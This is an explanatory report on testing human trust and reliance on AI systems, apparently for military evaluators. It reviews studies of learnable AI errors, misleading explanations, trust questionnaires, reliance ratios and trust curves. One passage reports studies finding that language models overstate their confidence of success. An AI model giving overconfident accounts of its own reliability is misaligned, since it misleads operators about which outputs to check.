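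On average, participants came closer to the best possible score as they played. In one participant's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. The participant learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The participant learned about those too, but made one more mistake on a small red circle before treating all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

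Participants scored higher when one description covered all of Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when they had to learn two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected performance. In the most consistent version, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted the description and right on all the others. In other versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted. Participants found these versions harder, but more of them chose the best action as the game went on. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted and also on 15% of the others, the share who chose the best action stayed near 50%.

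The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin made no errors outside the description, accepting a recommendation there always earned 4 cents. With a 15% error rate, accepting one earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Some participants may have worked out the pattern and found it barely worth using.

Bansal and colleagues found that systems with the same accuracy could produce different team scores, depending on how easy their errors were to learn. They suggest that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are more predictable. An update that changes when the system makes errors can undo what people have learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) discusses this problem.

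The researchers hired 25 people for each condition and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out spam. This may also have removed people who tried to learn Marvin's errors and failed, so the evidence for learning is weaker than it looks.

The design also made it easy to benefit from knowing when Marvin was wrong, because the compute button always gave the right answer. An analyst who doubts a target-recognition model has to search the image by eye and may miss the vehicle too. The researchers also inferred what participants knew from which recommendations they accepted and overrode, rather than asking separate questions of the kind used to score understanding. Someone who knew that Marvin was wrong about small circles but accepted the recommendation anyway would have looked the same as someone who didn't know.

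### When failures are hard to predict

A real AI system's failures may not follow a pattern as simple as "small circles". Current systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, which researchers call a "jagged frontier". If the failures are too irregular to learn, better training can't give operators an accurate mental model.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks.

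For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their reasoning could mislead them. Some participants saw the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. Others saw it track the positions of players in a football match and expected it to answer a nearly identical question, which it also got wrong.

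A more capable model can do worse on the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while a user of the first model gives it only arithmetic.

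To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

Score for one question = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if wrong, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will be right. The weight α is how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). In the assembly-line game, a wrong answer cost four times what a right one earned, so α would be 4 and the threshold 80%.

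When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The reversal alone is weak evidence for this, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold and the researchers used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low scores themselves are more worrying, because nearly all the weight at 99% falls on wrong answers. A score of 0.379 therefore implies that people would have given GPT-4 a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong.

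These are also estimates of people's beliefs, because the researchers trained a small language model on the survey and used it to predict what people would have believed about each pair. The study assumes that people have seen only one previous answer, whereas an operator may have seen hundreds. Nobody appears to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026, so it can't show how well people predict current systems.

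In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave people more experience before testing them. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants predicted whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. Each group saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

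Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents against 25), although the researchers had expected them to be more off-putting. Participants noticed the errors but seem to have lowered their bids too little. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, each use would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a fall of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

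The experiment doesn't settle whether people can learn a jagged frontier. The tool's errors followed diagram complexity in both groups, so even the surprising pattern was orderly. Average bids also don't show whether participants bid more for the diagrams that the tool could draw. Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easy the pattern is to learn. That work has barely begun, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes little earlier research comparing different patterns of AI errors.

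Some failures look irregular only because the operator can't see what causes them. Bansal and colleagues point out that a model may use information that its user doesn't have, so cases that differ for the model look identical to the person. For example, a target-recognition model might fail at low camera angles while the analyst's screen doesn't show the angle. Showing it could help the analyst learn to predict failures that otherwise seem random. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers also identify where a model is weak and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases.

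Testers can check whether the failures are learnable by giving operators plenty of practice with feedback and then asking them to predict failures in new cases. If the operators' d-prime stays near zero, more of the same training is unlikely to help. The developers would then have to make the failures more regular, or the organisation would have to require a check on every output that matters.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

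An explanation could help an operator judge each output without first learning the system's failures. But it can also make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 participants and three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the first experiment, participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence.

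The discrimination score, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants' ratings scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

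Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and people used to better answers might reasonably have expected more. This selection wouldn't explain the poor discrimination, because AUC depends on how people rank the answers, not on their average confidence.

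The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the long explanations gave an average AUC of 0.54, no better than the 0.57 for statements of a few words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

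Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little about subjects such as high-school physics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

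How much understanding helps a team also depends on the operator's own skill at the task, so a result like this does not prove that understanding is useless. Suppose a target-recognition model is right on 80 images out of 100, and two analysts know exactly which 20 it gets wrong (invented figures). One analyst gets 15 of those 20 right by eye, so the team scores 95. The other gets only two right, so the team scores 82. Because their understanding is identical, the 13-point difference comes entirely from their skill at the task. Testers who want to measure how much understanding helps should therefore also run unaided trials on the cases that the system gets wrong.

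Matching the wording to the model's confidence can also mislead because the confidence itself may be wrong. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its chances of success on 1,140 Python coding tasks, although the Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence. An engineer who uses a coding agent's stated confidence to choose which changes to review may therefore check too few of the difficult ones.

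### Telling people about the limits

A simpler approach is to tell people before they start where the system is unreliable. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the UK public, who judged an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 cases, each presented with the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

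The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups, which received different introductions. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, but was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Everyone then rated how far they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was.

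People who had learned about these limits trusted the predictions more than those who had seen no examples, with average ratings of about 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It isn't clear that the limits themselves caused the difference, because the group that saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, without the warning about distorted pictures, did not differ significantly from either group. Perhaps people trust a system more when they know more about it, even if some of what they know is unfavourable.

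Higher trust can be better or worse calibrated, depending on how well the AI performs. Ventura and colleagues compared the case-by-case trust ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. In three of the six comparisons, calibration differed significantly between the group that saw the limits and the group that saw no examples, but the researchers describe the differences as inconsistent. They found no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system after adjusting for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

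They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introduction explained about 3% more. But part of the 31% probably comes from the way calibration is calculated. If every participant rated every case at 70%, those whose AI was right on 70% of cases would count as perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right on 50% would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation, even though nobody had noticed how well the AI performed. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

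In the melanoma study, calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, whereas the assembly-line workers found out after every decision whether they had gained or lost money. The melanoma study therefore can't show that people don't learn about a system from experience. Many real users are in a similar position to its participants, because they may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right, if they ever do.

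The study also did not measure reliance. Participants rated the predictions but never had to accept or reject one, or decide whether to send a patient to a doctor. A hospital that wants to know whether a warning prevents missed melanomas would have to record those decisions.

### Knowing a limit and acting on it

An operator may understand a system and still let its mistakes through. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. The researchers gave them different descriptions of the assistant to induce different mental models. Those with a "structural" mental model, a picture of how a system works inside, showed a better understanding of the assistant and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

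The study is small, but it gives a reason not to assume that operators will supervise a system better once they are taught how it works. The explanation may only make them more comfortable with it. The result doesn't mean that knowing where a system fails is harmful, because someone can know how a writing assistant produces its suggestions without knowing that some of them will be ungrammatical.

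Operators also have to notice when a limit applies. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assessed trajectories and the researchers cut its accuracy from 100% to 60%. Participants who received information about the surrounding conditions were better at judging when to follow its suggestions. Testers need to count agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions, as the researchers did. The researchers also measured overall agreement, with 60% as the ideal, but a person who agreed at random 60% of the time would meet that criterion while following 60% of the wrong suggestions.

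Heavy workload could make operators less likely to act on what they know. Bansal, Steyvers, Ventura and their colleagues did not vary workload, so their experiments can't show how much of their knowledge people still use when they are busy. In the Kuwait case, even a Patriot crew that knew about the false alarms would have had to remember them, connect them to the track on the screen and hold fire within about a minute at most.

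Testers can measure the gap between what operators understand and how they perform by testing the same failure modes three times, with different cases each time. Operators first predict the failures without time pressure, then do the task at a normal pace, and then do it at the highest workload expected in service. Suppose an analyst predicts 18 of 20 failures, then overrides the system on 17 of 20 at the normal pace but only 9 of 20 at the highest workload (invented figures). This analyst already knows the failure modes, so more lessons about them would do little. Fewer images per hour, or an alert when the camera angle drops too low, would help more. An analyst who predicts only 9 of the 20 failures without time pressure needs the lessons first.

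## How are trust and reliance measured, and when do they match the system's performance?

An analyst who accepts a wrong output at the busiest moment of a trial may have trusted the model or had no time to check it. To tell these apart, testers ask operators how much they trust the system, record which outputs the operators accept, reject and check, and compare both with the system's performance.

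### Why high trust is not the aim

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, warn testers not to treat high trust as a success. If developers design a system to maximise trust, operators will trust it too much, and vendors gain from high trust whether or not the system deserves it. But Pentagon officials expect that troops who doubt an AI system won't use it to its full potential, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. The DoD guidebook on developmental testing lists calibrated trust, rather than high trust, among the areas to test.

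In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe well-matched trust in terms of resolution and specificity, as well as calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity).

An operator can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose a target-recognition model is right 95% of the time by day and 55% at dusk, and an analyst estimates 78% and 74% (all figures invented). With equal numbers of images from each period, the averages nearly match, at 75% for the model and 76% for the analyst's estimates, but the analyst's estimate drops only four points when performance drops 40. An analyst with better functional specificity might trust the model to find vehicles but not to tell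 a tank from a lorry. One with better temporal specificity would become more careful as the light faded, rather than a week later. A single trust rating at the end of the day can't show these differences, so testers need separate ratings for each function and condition that matters.

How closely trust should follow performance depends on whether the AI's errors have a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, operators do best by always relying on the AI if it performs better than they do on average, and never relying on it if it performs worse. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier example in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. Always relying on the automation would be appropriate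 there, and an operator who judged each case would make the team perform worse.

### The main questionnaires

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Questionnaires are much more common than physiological measures such as eye tracking, which need expensive equipment and training.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. Operators rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, and testers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Researchers used the scale for two decades with little further validation. Later statistical analyses mostly found two related factors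 instead of one, and the Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed trust data on that basis. An operator who finds a system dependable but is also wary of it would have a middling overall average, much like an operator with no strong opinion, so testers should report the two parts separately.

IDA's Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is shorter, with nine statements rated from 1 to 7. Four cover understanding ("I understand the limitations of the system") and five cover performance ("The system performs consistently"). Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that defence researchers had previously inferred trust from reliance and needed a validated way to measure it directly. IDA found the same two-part structure in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related measures. These results are reasonable evidence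 that the scale measures an attitude, but they don't show that it predicts what operators do.

TOAST's four understanding items are self-ratings, so they can't replace a prediction test. An autonomous wingman that finds good solutions its pilot didn't expect would score badly on another item, "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds".

Malle and Ullman's multidimensional scale has 16 items and separates trust in performance from moral trust. Their earlier research had found that the words people associate with trust fall into similar groups. Operators rate how well words such as "reliable", "capable", "ethical" and "sincere" describe the system, and can answer that a word does not fit. The separation is useful for a system that negotiates or gives personal advice, because users may think it competent but doubt that it is acting in their interest. For a model that draws boxes around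 vehicles, operators may answer "does not fit" for half of the items.

### Problems with trust ratings

The order of the statements may influence the answers. The Jian scale puts its five distrust items first, starting with "The system is deceptive". Reading this may make an operator wonder whether a radar classifier is deceptive, even if they had never suspected it before. Shuffling the items would spread the effect across them, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, a 2025 review of how researchers use the scale, points out that changes can easily undermine a validated measure. A tester who shuffles the items should therefore compare the scores only with others collected the same way.

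Operators may also interpret "the system" differently when they rate it, as the classifier, the display, the whole aircraft or the company that built it. One of the four items that Schemmer and colleagues used in an experiment was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Their AI classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, so it is hard to know how participants interpreted this item. Participants' answers to the four items were consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.89, but people can answer consistently even when the questions are unclear.

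Some items in a trust questionnaire may not match its designers' definition of trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rates a questionnaire whose designers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions. The questionnaire scores 62% against the database's list of guidelines, and one guideline it fails is that the final items should capture trust as the designers defined it.

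Ratings predict behaviour only moderately, which is the most serious problem for testers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated themselves as more reliant on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. A tester who used them to identify the operators most likely to accept a bad recommendation would often pick the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

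A weak correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour does not prove that questionnaires measure trust badly. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that most questionnaires capture beliefs about whether a system deserves trust, while behaviour also depends on other things, such as how risky a decision seems. Timing also matters, because researchers record behaviour during a mission but usually hand out the questionnaire afterwards, when trust may have changed.

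### Tying the questions to the task

*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) presents MATRIX, an instrument intended to make the questions more specific. It measures "responsivity", a machine's ability to support people's needs and expectations beyond its basic function. Its 23 items fall under six headings, including anticipation, communication and alignment with shared goals. One item is "The machine detects when a human counterpart has missed task-relevant information". For each item, the operator rates how beneficial the behaviour would be, how often it occurs and how well the machine does it. The benefit rating helps evaluators distinguish failures at important behaviours from failures at ones nobody needs.

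Testers can also reword the items to suit the machine and task. For an aerial-image analyst, the item above might become "The model alerts me when I have passed over a vehicle without marking it". This removes most of the doubt about what "the system" means, but it makes scores harder to compare between systems.

Lee and colleagues are trying MATRIX in a simulated intelligence task, in which members of the public search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with the help of a language model. The model has two versions, one designed to be more responsive. In pilot data, the more responsive version received higher scores and rewording the items made them easier to interpret, but some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses. Lee and colleagues still list the relation between responsivity, trust and performance as a research question. For now, MATRIX can help developers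 find out what operators think is missing from a system, but testers shouldn't use its scores to measure trust or predict reliance.

### Recording what operators do

Software can log most reliance behaviour without interrupting the operator. Each common measure has an innocent explanation that testers need to rule out:

| Measure | What testers record | What else could produce a high value |
|---|---|---|
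| Acceptance | Share of outputs that the operator accepts | The operator had already reached the same answer |
| Override | Share of outputs that the operator rejects or changes | The system was often wrong |
| Checking | Share of outputs that the operator verifies before deciding | A standing procedure requires a check |
| Response time | Time between the output and the decision | The operator was busy with another task |
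| Switching | Share of first answers that the operator changes to match the system | The first answers were guesses |

Hartzler and colleagues recorded several of these behaviours in a simulated search after a tornado in Houston. The 28 participants directed either four or eight drones to find survivors and deliver supplies. The system recommended flight paths, which participants could open and inspect before accepting or rejecting them. They could also reject the whole list without opening any paths, or accept without opening any, in which case the software picked a path at random. If they did nothing for a minute, the software recorded the recommendations as ignored.

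Every three minutes, the recommendations switched between good paths and poor ones, which might lead through smoke or out of the search area. Nobody told the participants about the switches. Participants could update an on-screen number at any time to show how much they trusted the recommendations. Behaviour that suggested high trust was more common when this number was high, which supports the argument that asking at the right moment brings ratings and behaviour closer together. The sample was small, though, and keeping a trust score up to date may itself make people think harder about the recommendations.

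Participants could accept a path with or without looking at it, and the log recorded the two separately, whereas a simple count would have combined them. A log should also distinguish between kinds of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who consulted the underlying evidence tended to rate themselves as less reliant on the AI, while those who used the AI's own explanation tended to rate themselves as more reliant. An analyst who reads the model's reasons for drawing a box and one who opens the infrared image have both checked the model's output, but only the infrared image provides evidence that doesn't come from the model.

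### Connecting actions with reasons

Evaluators can't tell from even a detailed log why an operator accepted an output, because trust is only one of the things that affect reliance. For human-systems integration, CDAO therefore advises combining behaviour, survey answers and interviews, and linking all three to the same event.

In an invented example, an analyst accepts a box around what looks like bare ground, and the box turns out to contain only a warm rock. The log shows that the analyst took two seconds and never opened the infrared image, which on its own suggests too much trust. Immediately afterwards, though, the analyst rates trust in the output at 2 out of 7, and in the interview says that 30 images were waiting and the infrared image takes ten seconds to load. This analyst needs a faster display or fewer images. If the analyst had given a rating of 6 and said "it's never wrong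 about camouflage", the remedy would be training on this kind of error.

An average trust score for the day and a general interview about the system could not separate these explanations, because neither would refer to the warm rock. To link the evidence, the software has to stamp each output with a time and an identifier, operators have to give the rating at the next natural pause, and the interviewer needs a recording to replay. Testers can't do this for every output, so they should decide beforehand which events will trigger an interview, such as every staged failure and a random selection of correct outputs. If they interview operators only after mistakes, operators will soon learn that an interview means the system was wrong.

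### Separating good advice from bad

Acceptance rates are more informative when testers calculate them separately for right and wrong system outputs. Testers can then report the share of wrong outputs that operators accepted (over-reliance) and the share of right outputs they rejected (under-reliance). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

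These shares still mix cases in which the AI changed someone's mind with cases in which it merely agreed with them. An analyst who would have missed a vehicle anyway, and accepts an output that also misses it, counts as over-reliant even though the model had no effect on the answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice, and count only the cases where the two disagree:

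Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse.

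In an invented example, two operators each judge 200 images as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Each operator's first answer matches the AI's on 130 images, and the operator keeps those answers. On another 50, the operator's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. On the remaining 20, the operator's is right and the AI's is wrong.

| | Operator D | Operator E |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer (of 50) | 35 | 45 |
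| Kept own right answer (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| All switches to the AI's answer (of 70) | 47 | 47 |
| Right after switching or keeping (of 70) | 43 | 63 |

Both operators switched 47 times, so both ended up agreeing with the AI on 177 of the 200 images, an acceptance rate of 88.5%. This rate doesn't show that one operator gave 20 more correct answers than the other.

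Testers need to read the two ratios together. Operator D had a respectable-looking RAIR of 0.70 but also switched in 12 of the 20 cases (60%) in which the AI was wrong, so D followed good advice only slightly more often than bad advice. If testers treat a switch to good advice as a hit and a switch to bad advice as a false alarm, D's d-prime is 0.27 and E's is 2.56.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 39% with the highlighting and 30% without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (69% and 72%). Average trust was 4.4 out of 7 in one group and 4.45 in the other, so a tester who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

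Without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, which suggests that they mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 72% as a sign that this group could largely recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, a modest sign that people had begun to tell good advice from bad. The task was also unusual, because the researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was right half the time, compared with its normal 86%, and people working alone were right on only about 55%.

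A gain on one ratio is not enough, because the other can fall. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, ranging from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss. People seem to have followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

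A single "appropriate reliance" score can hide whether operators can tell right advice from wrong. In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator follows 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The operator follows right advice in 64 cases and overrides wrong advice in 8, for a score of 72. If a new display raises both follow rates by 5 percentage points, the score rises to 68 + 7 = 75, although the operator is no better at recognising errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The study cautions against treating the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

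The ratios also depend on how many cases fall into each group, and which ones. If an expert's first answer is wrong on only three images, their RAIR can take only four values. Operator D's RSR comes from 20 cases, and two more correct refusals would have raised it from 0.40 to 0.50. Two operators with different skills will also be wrong on different images, so a gap between their ratios may partly reflect how hard those images were.

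### Measuring what poor reliance costs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Accepting advice that has a 95% chance of being right is sensible, even if the advice proves wrong. They also point to a contradiction in earlier research. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human apparently relied on the AI too little, yet researchers often blame most of the lost performance on people accepting wrong advice.

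Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from whether they choose the right occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the human's first answer, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the best score one could expect from choosing between the two answers case by case, using the information available.
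- The matched benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real operator did.

Guo and colleagues then divide the lost performance into two parts:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − matched benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (matched benchmark − operator's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Operator D's 70 disagreements with the AI illustrate this scoring, which gives one point for each right answer. The AI was right on 50 of them and D's first answer was right on 20, so the baseline is 50. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would score 70. If that person had to follow the AI exactly 47 times, they would miss three of its right answers and score 67. D scored 43.

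D's reliance loss is therefore (70 − 67) ÷ (70 − 50) = 0.15, and the discrimination loss is (67 − 43) ÷ 20 = 1.2. D followed the AI about as often as an ideal operator would, but on the wrong occasions. D would have scored seven points more by accepting everything. Telling D to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would recover at most three of the 27 lost points. Operator E has the same reliance loss, but a discrimination loss of only 0.2.

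A benchmark of 70 is too high if nothing on the screen shows which answer is right. Suppose the only useful clue is the camera angle. Of the 70 disagreements, 25 are at low angles, where D's first answer is right 17 times, and 45 are at higher angles, where the AI is right 42 times. The best policy is to keep one's own answer at low angles and follow the AI elsewhere, which scores 59. D still loses about 15 points to poor discrimination and less than one to misplaced reliance. If Operator E saw the same images and scored 63, E either was lucky or noticed a clue the testers missed. Guo and colleagues handle this uncertainty by calculating an upper limit, treating every case as fully knowable, and a lower limit, grouping similar cases together.

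Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on, so reducing over-reliance would have addressed the smaller problem.

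In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their answers as well as the AI's. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown a team outperforming the AI alone. Testers can check for this problem in a pilot before running a full trial.

### Choosing a measure for the test

RAIR, RSR and the two losses all require operators to answer before they see the advice. This is practical in a developmental test, where an analyst can mark vehicles on an image and then see the model's boxes. The ratios are enough to compare two displays on the same images. Guo and colleagues' method is worth the extra work when developers have to choose between remedies, or when some mistakes are more serious than others, because testers can weight the score by how serious each mistake is. For example,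 if a wrong strike is far worse than a missed vehicle, the appropriate reliance level falls even though the model hasn't changed.

Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour that testers want to observe. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, Fogliato and colleagues had people assess defendants' risk of re-arrest, showing them the AI's recommendation either from the start or only after they gave their own estimate, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores differed between the two arrangements. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first answer, so most published figures come from people who had already committed to one.

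An operational test usually can't ask operators to decide before they see the computer's answer. A Patriot crew sees the computer's label as soon as a track appears, and asking the crew to classify every track first would change the job. Testers can instead log acceptance, overrides, checking and response time, and group the results by whether the computer was right. To estimate what the crew would have decided alone, they can show the same tracks without labels to comparable crews. That gives a group average but can't show whether the computer changed a particular operator's mind.

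Questionnaires are useful for measuring attitudes, such as whether troops are willing to use a system at all or which of its functions they doubt. They can also show where to investigate further, such as when acceptance stays high but trust is low. Evaluators shouldn't use them to judge whether operators rely on the system safely.

Research offers no pass mark that testers can adopt for any of these measures. Schemmer and colleagues suggest counting reliance as appropriate when the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, but their participants did not reach that standard. It would also be the wrong standard for some systems, because a team could meet it and still accept too many of the rare errors that kill people. Testers also can't tell from typical experimental scores what to expect of a trained crew, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed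 used novices.

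## How does trust change with repeated use, and how is the change measured?

Two operators who give the same trust rating at the end of a test may have reached it in opposite ways. In this invented example, two analysts rate their trust in a target-recognition model from 0 to 100 before they start and after every ten images:

| Images completed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator F | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
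| Operator G | 90 | 90 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Operator F began with doubts and has trusted the model more after every batch. Operator G trusted it almost completely at first, but lost trust when it missed an obvious vehicle between images 10 and 20, and that trust is still recovering. A single rating after image 40 would be 70 for both, so the tester could not tell from it that F's trust is still climbing, or that G may have accepted the first ten outputs without much checking.

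A trust rating taken after a run also depends on what the operator remembers. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that such ratings hide changes during the run and can be skewed by primacy and recency effects, in which the first and last events count for too much.

### Asking during the task

A 12-item questionnaire is too long to fill in every few minutes, so testers who want to follow trust during a task usually repeat one short question, such as "How much do you trust the system now?" The answers, plotted over time, form a trust curve, which can be summarised by the area under it. The tester joins the ratings with straight lines, measures the area beneath them and divides by the length of the session to get average trust. Operator F's average is 50 and Operator G's is 62.5, so this measure distinguishes the two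 operators, which the final rating could not.

The area under the trust curve also loses information. An operator whose trust fell steadily from 70 to 30 would have the same average as Operator F. Testers should therefore publish the curve itself and mark on it when the system failed.

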